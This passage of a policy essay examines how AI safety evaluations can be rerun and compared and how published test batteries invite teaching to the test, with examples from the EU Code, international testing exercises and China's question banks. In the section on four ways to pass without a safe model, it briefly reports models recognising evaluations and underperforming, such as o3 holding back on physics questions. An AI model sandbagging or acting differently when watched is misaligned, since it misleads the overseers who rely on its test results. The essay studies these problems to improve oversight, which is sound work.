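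Answers that are worded differently often get the same score. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. The worst-affected model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can shift the score considerably. The variation on AIME disappeared when the researchers ran the model at higher numerical precision.

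A regulator could demand identical answers, but producing them slows the system down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a tractable engineering problem" and asks which parts of the process need it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The slowdown may explain why, according to *LLM-42* (2026), companies mostly reserve this mode for debugging and verification. An audit is a form of verification, and with some newer designs a host could use the slower mode only for the auditor's requests.

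Getting identical answers on every rerun would help most in checking logs. If the log of a run set up this way contains an answer that the stored model doesn't give under the same conditions, the auditor has good reason to suspect an error or a forgery. Identical answers would help less in measuring danger, because customers will get varied answers and ten identical runs reveal no more than one.

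### When the model, the judge or a website has changed

An auditor who uses a different host from the developer may get different chips and batch sizes, like those in the 12 setups. The host may also compress the model or limit it to shorter conversations. To check whether these differences affect the results, the auditor can send the same control prompts to both hosts and compare the answers.

Control prompts can also help expose a silent update, in which the developer changes a model without changing its name. The developer would have to record the answers on the day of the original test so the auditor could repeat the prompts months later and compare the results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a host has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. If the answers vary even without an update, the auditor has to send each prompt many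 times and compare how often each answer appears.

The judge can change too. Suppose the company that hosts the judge model withdraws it, and the auditor has to use another. If the new judge also flags 3% of the answers that the old one rated harmless, the harmful rate rises from 8% to almost 11%, although the model under test is the same. The auditor can check for this without the old judge by having the new one grade the developer's saved answers. If it rates about 11% of those harmful, the gap comes from the change of judge.

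Differences between judges can be much larger than 3%. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a test of AI agents in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter on the Mandarin Chinese tasks.

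Tests that use the internet are also harder to repeat exactly because websites change or disappear. In one hacking exercise, Seah and colleagues saw an agent fail to download a file that was still available in an ordinary browser. The test environment was probably the cause, and both models failed all ten attempts at that exercise. The score would have been the same if the site had removed the file. A developer can avoid relying on live websites by storing copies of the files and pages an exercise needs, but this works less well when an agent can browse freely, because nobody can know in advance which pages it will open.

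### Do 8% and 11% agree?

Even if nothing has changed, two runs can differ by chance. A standard test divides the gap between two scores by the gap that chance would typically produce. With n items in each run, scores p₁ and p₂, and p as their average, the formula is:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would produce such a value only about 5% of the time. The formula treats the two runs as independent samples, as if each tester had drawn its own items at random.

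| Items in each run | Harmful answers | z | 95% range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 and 55 | 1.6 | −0.6 to 6.6 points |
| 2,000 | 160 and 220 | 3.2 | 1.2 to 4.8 points |

With 500 items in each run, a three-point gap doesn't establish a difference, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in nine even if the true rates were equal. With 2,000 items in each run, it would appear only about one time in 800, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A three-point gap reaches the usual 5% significance threshold (z = 1.96) at about 730 items per run.

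A z of 1.6 doesn't show that the scores agree, though. The range in the table includes zero, but also a true gap of more than six points, which could separate an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. A developer that wanted to pass this check could use a very small test. With 50 items in each run, even scores of 8% and 18% give a z of only about 1.5. To show agreement, the auditor needs enough data to rule out any gap that would matter.

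### Comparing item by item

The auditor in this example used the developer's own 500 items, so the runs aren't independent samples. Some requests are harder to refuse than others and will tend to produce harmful answers in both runs. The auditor can therefore compare the results item by item and count only those that switched. McNemar's test divides the difference between the number of switches in each direction by the square root of the total number of switches.

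| | Many switches | Few switches |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in both runs | 10 | 35 |
| Harmful only in the developer's run | 30 | 5 |
| Harmful only in the auditor's run | 45 | 20 |
| z | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In both columns, the developer found 40 harmful answers and the auditor found 55. In the left column, 75 items switched, 45 from harmless to harmful and 30 the other way, a split that could easily be chance. In the right column, only 25 items switched, and 20 of them went from harmless to harmful. The right column gives the auditor good evidence of a difference with just 500 items, but only if the developer has supplied its result for every item.

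Item-by-item comparison also works with repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test to count tasks that the agent starts or stops solving consistently. It also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare how many times the agent solved each task in two settings. The second test can detect an improvement from two successes in five runs to four in five.

Averaging repeated runs gives a steadier result. Suppose 420 of the 500 requests never get a harmful answer, and each of the other 80 gets one half the time. The average is 8%, but two honest testers who each run the items once will typically get results about 1.3 percentage points apart. If each tester averages five runs, the typical difference falls to about 0.6 points, and a gap of three points would be very hard to explain by chance.

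### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

AI agents' results vary especially widely because agents take many steps, and a small early difference can change what they do later. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on automated tests, reports that the same agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently gets different results. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task.

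If an agent completes a task 70% of the time, two single runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An auditor whose single run fails where the developer reported a success has little reason to doubt the developer's report. The researchers ask NIST to warn that a single run doesn't establish reliable capability, and to recommend that reports show how much the results for each task vary between runs.

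The average score doesn't show this variation. Suppose one model always solves the same 12 of 100 hacking exercises, while another has a 50% chance of solving each of 24 and never solves the rest. Both average 12, but the first will get 12 in every rerun, while the second will usually get between 7 and 17. The second is also more dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, because it would almost certainly solve all 24 exercises given ten attempts at each.

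More capable models aren't necessarily more consistent. The Princeton researchers found that, among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. Their measure of reliability covers consistency across repeated runs, but also how well a model handles reworded instructions and whether it can predict its own failures.

Even two successful runs can look very different in the logs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the comment, measures whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order separately from whether it succeeds. It makes more sense for an auditor to compare how often the agent succeeds than to expect the same commands in both logs.

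### These items and all items of the kind

A rerun of the 500 requests can confirm that the model gives harmful answers to about 8% of them. A regulator is more likely to care about all the similar requests people might send. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the score on a fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and the score on all potential items of the same kind "generalized accuracy". Their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), shows that the two need different calculations of uncertainty.

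In the example with 80 unpredictable requests, the 95% margins around the 8% would be:

| Runs of the 500 items | Margin for these 500 items | Margin for all similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.8 points | ±2.4 points |
| 5 | ±0.8 points | ±1.8 points |
| Very many | Close to zero | ±1.6 points |

More runs can make the score on these 500 requests as precise as needed, but they can't show whether the requests happen to be easier or harder to refuse than similar ones. Only adding new requests can bring the second margin below 1.6 points. Even that margin assumes that the 500 requests are a fair sample, which they won't be if the developer picked the ones its model handles well.

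Evaluators often calculate both margins by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. In tests of 22 models, this made the margins for benchmark accuracy much too wide, according to NIST's *New Report*. In a dispute over a rerun, a developer could use the wide margins to argue that its score is consistent with the auditor's, even when the correct margins don't overlap.

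Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The mixed models gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but they require more assumptions about the data. An auditor who uses them should state those assumptions, because a developer that dislikes the result will probably challenge them.

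### What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran shared tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

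The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%. The British score was 94.8%, and its stated error range still didn't overlap with the American one.

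On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's run, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the prompt. None of these scores was a mistake, but someone who saw only the numbers might have thought the teams had tested different models.

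*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Seah and colleagues describe the third, which covered agents. For its hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and an Australian team agreed on a common starting configuration and then changed one setting at a time. They ran two models, labelled E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode, with ten attempts at each task.

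Even with a shared configuration, many results varied from one attempt to the next. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode exercises in some attempts but not in others, and for Model F the number was 45. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Other tests may need more or fewer attempts.

Most of the settings the teams changed had little effect on the success rate. The clearest exception was temperature, because Model E did worse at higher temperatures. Model F was less sensitive to temperature, possibly because two other settings already limited its choice of words. Two testers who both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore allow very different amounts of randomness.

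UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, describes Model F as the one that got worse at higher temperatures, but the statistical analysis and charts in the full report indicate that it was Model E. Someone who planned a rerun from the summary alone would have adjusted the wrong model's settings.

The teams also found faults in the exercises. The instructions for one Intercode exercise named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved those exercises in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure. But an auditor who repaired the environment before the rerun without reporting it might get a higher score than the developer and wrongly conclude that the developer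 had hidden something.

### Access and cost

To rerun a test, the auditor needs the original model, which the developer's public service may not provide. The service may add safeguards that weren't there during the original test, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. A regulator could require the developer to keep a copy of the model and the software that ran it, and to give auditors secure access to both. Storing a copy costs far less than keeping the model in service for customers.

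A full run of the hacking tests in the third joint exercise could use almost 3 billion tokens for one model, with 119 tasks, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $6,000. The actual token cost would be lower, because many attempts end well before the limit, but staff time to set up the test and read the logs would be extra.

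A configuration mistake can make a rerun much more expensive. When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, token use on Intercode rose by 604 million for Model E and 372 million for Model F because the models had to find longer workarounds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators start with a small trial to limit costs, which should also catch most errors of this kind.

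Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many test items. To detect a gap of one point between two scores near 10%, each tester would need roughly 6,600 items if the samples were independent. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with lightweight tests and ask what result would change the decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For example, an auditor checking a developer's reported 8% against a legal limit of 30% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 8% or 9%.

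### Agreement within a declared margin

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, governments in the network agree that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", and should include uncertainty estimates. They haven't settled how close a repeated score has to be to the original, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't give a number either. For most tests, a regulator can reasonably demand that the scores agree within a margin declared before the rerun.

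Suppose the declared margin is two points, and each tester runs the 500 requests five times. With the run-to-run variation from the earlier example, the difference between their averages is accurate to within about 1.1 points.

- If the auditor gets 8.5%, the true gap is probably between −0.6 and 1.6 points. The whole range is inside the margin, so the scores agree.
- If the auditor gets 11%, the range is 1.9 to 4.1 points. It extends across the edge of the margin, so the testers need more runs.
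- If both testers then run the items ten times and still get 8% and 11%, the range narrows to between 2.2 and 3.8 points. The scores disagree.

The regulator should cap the margin allowed between the original score and a rerun, because a developer could otherwise declare one so wide that no rerun could contradict the original. The margin should be narrower when the score is close to a legal limit. It should also depend on how large a gap would matter, since with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

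When the scores disagree, the developer should have to share its code, logs and item-by-item results so that both sides can look for the cause. The regulator shouldn't treat the gap as proof of dishonesty. Singapore's first GSM8K score was more than six points below its corrected one, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

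## How a published battery can become a compliance checklist

Two testers can get scores within half a point of each other and still be wrong about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a battery contains 500 plainly worded requests for help with weapons, and the model refuses all of them when the developer runs the test and when an auditor repeats it. The model might still help someone who disguises one of those requests as a chemistry exam question, and running the same battery again would not reveal this.

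Paskov and colleagues give an example of this gap between a score and the risk. Meta measured how often Llama 3 complied with requests for harmful content, but didn't test what the model would do after someone removed its safeguards, which takes only some cheap additional training. An outsider might well have reproduced Meta's results, but they were poor evidence about what a criminal could do with the model.

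A good score on a safety test may not reflect work on safety. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often come from a model's size and general ability. A developer could then report better safety scores every year just because its models were getting larger.

A regulator that accepts only tests anyone can rerun may widen the gap. Software can easily check whether a model found a flag, but not whether it would mislead its supervisors over several weeks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading puts pressure on evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what they want to know. A test can also become less valid over time even if reruns still give the same results. When the regulator publishes the 500 requests, they may be a fair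 sample of what criminals ask for, but a poor one after developers have trained on them for two years.

### Four ways to pass without a safe model

A developer may fix only what the battery tests. If the battery covers phishing emails and nerve agents, the developer trains the model to refuse help with both, however the user words the request. The model is somewhat safer, but it may still explain how to sabotage a water plant. School exams have a similar problem. Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) describes research on groups of students who switched from one standardised test to another. They did worse on the new test at first and then improved. When they went back to the old test, they did worse on it than before the switch. Much of their improvement was apparently specific to the test they were preparing for.

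Training on the test items, or on their format, is narrower still. The model learns to refuse the 500 requests in the battery but helps when somebody rewords them. Developers sometimes disclose that they trained on test material. According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed in its GPT-4 technical report that it used data from two mathematics benchmarks in training to improve the model's reasoning.

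A developer can also leave the model as it is and pick settings that give a low score, such as a weak scaffold or a small token budget. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tries to prevent this by requiring testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and to match the tools and scaffolds its users are expected to have. But if a regulator prescribes one simple scaffold to compare companies, every developer will get a low score without breaking any rule.

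Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The Code counts it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. In Kirgis and colleagues' example of o3 holding back on physics questions and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, the models reasoned about the scoring as well as the task. Neither case shows how common such behaviour is.

Publishing a battery probably makes it easier for models to recognise, because its instructions and file names can end up in training data along with articles about what the test is for. If a developer trains a model until it passes, the model may learn to stop the bad behaviour altogether or only when a prompt looks like a test, and the score would be the same either way. The Code requires developers to report the limitations of their safeguards, such as when training on examples of bad behaviour makes later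 instances harder to identify.

An exact rerun would reproduce the pass in all four cases. Other checks would have a better chance of exposing the problem:

| Reason for the pass | What may still be dangerous | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed only the tested behaviours | Behaviours that aren't on the list | Tests of other behaviours |
| The developer trained on the items or their format | The tested behaviours, in different words | Reworded items |
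| The developer chose favourable settings | What the model can do with better settings | Stronger prompts, tools and budgets |
| The model recognised the test | What the model does outside tests | Realistic tasks and access to the model's reasoning |

### When it pays to announce the test

Keeping tests secret isn't always better. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asked whether schools should tell students what will be on an exam, and compared the problem to deterring speeding.

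In the 2004 version of Lazear's model, there are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if caught. If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine per mile is K × G/Z. Drivers will speed everywhere if this is less than V, and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations and K is greater than V, drivers obey the limit on those G miles and speed on the rest. Announcing therefore deters more speeding when V is between K × G/Z and K.

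The same model applies to an AI test battery. Suppose an AI system has 100 dangerous behaviours, each costs the developer one unit to fix (perhaps €1 million), and the regulator can test 10 of them. The developer pays a penalty for each tested behaviour it hasn't fixed. If the tests are secret, each behaviour has a one-in-ten chance of being tested, so the expected penalty for leaving it unfixed is a tenth of the full penalty.

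| Penalty | Expected penalty per behaviour with secret tests | Fixes with announced tests | Fixes with secret tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 10 | 100 |

When tests are secret, a developer facing a penalty of 5 fixes nothing, because the expected penalty of 0.5 is less than the 1 it would spend on a fix. Its choice changes at a penalty of 10, and at 15 it fixes everything. Disclosure therefore works better than secrecy when enforcement is weak, but worse when it is strong.

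A regulator can also strengthen enforcement by running more tests. At a penalty of 5, 25 secret tests would raise the expected penalty to 1.25, and the developer would fix all 100 behaviours. Lazear concludes that keeping the questions secret is better when testing is cheap. Automated AI tests are often cheap to run once written, which strengthens the case for secrecy.

The regulator can also reveal only part of what it will test. Lazear notes that over the July 4 weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would check for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80. Drivers knew which road would be patrolled but not where on it the patrols would be. An AI regulator with 10 tests and a penalty of 5 could publish a list of 45 behaviours and test 10 of them at random. The expected penalty for leaving any one of them unfixed would be about 1.1, so the developer would fix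 all 45. It would fix only 10 if it knew the exact tests, and none if it knew nothing about them.

The right choice also depends on the developer's own motives. Lazear finds that less predictable checks suit teachers who already want to teach well. If each fix is worth 0.6 to a developer because its customers want a safe model, the net cost of a fix is only 0.4. Secret tests with a penalty of 5 would then lead it to fix all 100 behaviours, while a competitor without that incentive would fix none.

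The timing of checks can vary as well. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police may minimise crime best by including occasional random crackdowns. A regulator with a small budget could similarly save some of its tests for intensive checks at unpredictable times.

### Where the speeding model fails for AI

A developer can pass a published test without fixing the behaviour it measures. If training on the exact test items costs a tenth as much as a real fix, a developer that cares only about the penalty will train on the items. Announcing the tests would then produce no real fixes, which removes the advantage of announcing them when enforcement is weak. Higher penalties don't solve this problem, because they also increase the reward for faking. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports that Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that schoolteachers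 may be more likely to cheat as the incentives for high scores increase. Some changed students' answers or obtained the exams in advance.

Lazear also assumes that a check always catches the offence, and the case for secrecy is weaker if it doesn't. An AI test can miss a dangerous behaviour because the prompt is poor or the model recognises the test. If a test detects an unfixed behaviour only half the time, a penalty of 15 under secrecy becomes an expected penalty of only 0.75 per behaviour, and the developer fixes none. With announced tests, the expected penalty would be 7.5 for each listed behaviour left unfixed, so the developer would fix the 10 on the list if it couldn't fake the fixes.

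Each fix is separate in the model, but in practice one training method might address many behaviours at once. If a general fix for all 100 behaviours cost 8, a developer facing 10 announced tests would choose it over 10 separate fixes costing 10 in total, and the AI system would become safer across all 100. This is the most promising case for published tests. But the developer would still have a reason to train on the 10 test items instead if doing so cost only 1 in total.

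Counting fixes can greatly overstate the benefit of a published list, because the harms from the listed behaviours may not be independent. Fixing 10 of the 100 behaviours is real progress if each is a different danger. But if all 100 are ways to get instructions for the same weapon, an attacker who finds 10 of them blocked can use one of the other 90.

Nobody has a complete list of what an AI model might do, so a regulator can't choose behaviours to test at random from the full range. Held-out items can stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but they still only test behaviours that someone has thought of.

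The case for publishing the exact items looks weaker for AI than for school exams, because faking is so easy. Publishing the range of behaviours the tests might cover is easier to defend.

### An exemption that depends partly on low scores

The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models shows how a checklist can give developers a reason to want low scores. Under Appendix 2.2, scoring no higher than an older reference model on light-weight benchmarks helps a new model avoid independent external evaluation.

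The exemption removes other outside checks. The Code normally requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including its available reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This duty doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the updates it would send the AI Office every six months.

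Imagine that a reference model solved 12 of 100 light-weight hacking exercises. The new model solves 20 with a good scaffold but only 12 with a poor one. The developer can't simply report the 12, because the Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities also apply to these benchmarks. It must meet several other conditions too:

- The benchmarks are relevant to the risk and at least state of the art. All scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
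- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- It knows of no difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.
- It has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

A low score alone is never enough, because the developer also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable one or complete the steps it skipped.

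However, most of these conditions depend on what the developer knows or can foresee. A developer that doesn't look hard for new dangers will know of fewer, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who might have found the ones it missed. The AI Office could object that the developer should have foreseen a danger, but it would need evidence that the danger existed.

The reference model may not have had much outside testing either. The Code lets developers use a model as the reference if it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, and if they know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This loophole is limited, because a leading model released today would probably score well above one from early 2025. Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to qualify.

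Small increases could also add up, because the Code doesn't expressly require a developer to keep using the same reference model. If each new model scored one point higher than the last and then became the reference for the next, the hacking score would rise from 12 to 20 in eight steps. Each new reference model would have to complete the Code's full risk assessment, and the AI Office could object at any point. But it would be safer to require a comparison with the last model that outsiders had tested.

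### What popular benchmarks leave out

A regulator that built a battery from popular tests could miss most of the dangers it was worried about. Prandi and colleagues examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which major AI companies commonly use. They had a language model sort the questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk, and a question could fall into more than one category.

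| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Some of the larger question counts overstate the battery's coverage. Most of the questions about false information come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, where a wrong answer counted as a false statement even if the model just didn't know. Another 813 questions counted as tests of whether a model's goals match human intentions. Most of these came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them correctly and still ignore its users' instructions.

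The study covers only popular general benchmarks, so developers may still test for the missing dangers in other ways before a release. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and many specialised tests, including the SecureBio tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their list of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies also has one fewer of each than the final Code.

The very small numbers are also uncertain. The researchers checked the language model's sorting against expert labels on 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons of mass destruction, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model recognised them. Still, even if the model missed nine out of ten such questions, there would be only about 170 in total, fewer than one in a thousand.

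These gaps matter for the Code's exemption because a developer needs benchmarks relevant to each risk. For example, a developer couldn't reasonably use a general knowledge test to show that a new model was no more likely to evade human control. If no good light-weight test exists for a risk, the sensible conclusion is that the exemption isn't available for it, but a developer in a hurry might instead use the nearest test it could find.

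### Why auditors may prefer a list

Auditors have their own reasons to like a published battery. Suppose two auditors each have 20 days to examine the same model. One runs all 100 official hacking exercises and signs the report. The other runs 60 of them and spends the remaining time on a new kind of attack that she suspects will work, but finds nothing. A year later, criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network with a technique that one of the 40 skipped exercises would have tested.

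If the hospital sues, the second auditor has to explain why she left out official tests. Her decision will look bad even if it was sensible when she made it. If the criminals had instead used a technique that wasn't on the list, the first auditor could have said he followed accepted practice. An auditor who expects to be judged this way has good reason to complete the list first and use her own judgement only if there is time left.

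Commercial pressure can also encourage auditors to check only what is on the list. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. An auditor who goes beyond the list costs more and may find problems that delay a release, so the developer may choose somebody else next year. Liability could have the opposite effect if courts held auditors responsible for ignoring an obvious danger that wasn't on the list. That would depend largely on whether the law treats completing the battery as a full defence.

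The Code doesn't promise developers such a defence. It describes itself as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the AI Act, but adds that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A law could apply the same principle to auditors. It could also protect an auditor who departs from the battery and records good reasons at the time.

Paskov and colleagues warned in 2024 that standards for AI evaluations could be "insufficient and potentially even harmful" if they didn't adapt to new technology and risks. They worried that extra procedures would discourage people from becoming evaluators or trying new methods, and that standards could make people less vigilant by creating a false sense that somebody was managing the risks. They proposed an EU taskforce of independent experts that would update the standards regularly, for example every 12 months.

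Updating the standards would help with outdated tests, but it would not necessarily change auditors' incentives, because an auditor who is afraid of being sued will follow a new list as closely as the old one.

### What defenders of published tests reply

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a known minimum is better than none. Without required tests, a careless developer might not check its model for hacking skills at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter of the EU Code as "a minimum standard of practice". Lazear's model supports this argument when enforcement is weak, since 10 fixes are better than zero.

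The argument is strongest when a test is hard to pass without a real improvement, such as one that requires a model to resist a wide range of attempts to remove its safeguards. It is weaker when the developer can train on a few hundred fixed questions. A minimum can also do harm if companies that used to do more start treating it as enough. Past published tests in China, the car industry and banking give some idea of how often that happens.

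Defenders also point out that published tests are easier to enforce. A developer that knew the questions, the scoring rule and the limit can't claim to have been surprised. A company fined for failing a secret test can reasonably ask to see the questions, and the regulator may have to reveal them in court. But the regulator can only enforce what it has published, so a developer that passes the battery and releases a dangerous model may escape punishment unless it also has a more general duty.

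A published battery doesn't have to be the only test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. The Code also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. It requires developers to update their reports if they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have materially undermined their case that a model's risks are acceptable. One example the Code gives is a development that undermines the external validity of their tests.

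Adding other tests to the published battery is probably the best answer to the checklist objection, but it works only if those tests can affect whether a model is released. If passing the battery is enough, a developer has little reason to pay for a month of open-ended testing that can only cause delay. The regulator can avoid this by treating passes and failures differently. A failure needs immediate attention because the developer knew the questions in advance. After a pass, the regulator should still check how the model performs on tests the developer hasn't seen.

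## What happened where regulators relied on known tests

China already makes companies test their AI models against a published list of risks before releasing the models to the public. Car makers and banks have faced known tests for much longer, and in some cases independent figures show what happened outside the tests.

### China's question banks

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

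TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, set the original numbers for the tests in its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and keeps those numbers. Its English translation is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. Both documents describe a general question bank and a refusal bank with two halves.

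| Questions | Minimum number | Random sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 for each method of grading | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

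The test is only partly fixed. The risks, minimum sizes and pass marks stay the same, but the company writes the questions itself and should update them at least once a month. People grade one sample of general answers, and software grades another.

Much of the test concerns political content. Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of "socialist core values", a category that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system but also terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination. Each of these 17 risks needs at least 50 questions in the general bank, while the other 14, such as breaches of privacy, need only 20 each. The questions the model should refuse need to cover only those 17 risks. TC260-003 also told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help to create biological weapons, but it set no test for these.

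Under the general pass mark, a model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and an answer that promotes terrorism counts no more against it than one that insults a profession. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but it would be a poor rule for answers that explain how to make a nerve agent.

The written rules give companies a lot of freedom. TC260-003 only recommended a size for the question banks, so a company with 1,500 general questions could still conclude that it fully met the requirements. It could also do all the testing itself, although three senior people had to sign the report. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% pass mark is in the main text, and the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

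The 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It doesn't appear to require them to keep those questions out of the final test, so a company could train the model on the same questions it later uses to grade it.

### How Chinese companies responded

Practice is stricter than the standard's text. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 general questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. The technology company NetEase advised developers to aim for a 97% refusal rate instead of 95%, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft of the national standard.

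Companies also have to submit their question banks to the authorities, who run their own tests before a model's release. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reports that CAC officials question the models directly, including about President Xi Jinping. Bit Wise notes that the official tests may differ from those in the standard. A company that passed its own test by writing 2,000 easy questions might well fail the regulator's.

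The Wall Street Journal also reported that preparing for the test is so hard that an industry of specialised agencies has emerged to help companies pass. People familiar with the matter compared this to preparing for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). (Despite that title, the 2,000 questions are the general ones, and the 95% refusal rate applies to the separate refusal bank.) This preparation isn't necessarily superficial, since an agency that finds gaps in a model's safeguards may also improve its responses to ordinary users.

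Independent research suggests that the political controls extend well beyond the official questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five foreign models no more than 2.8%. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was a version released before the 2023 rules took effect. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the difference.

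A test that only counted refusals would have missed some false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

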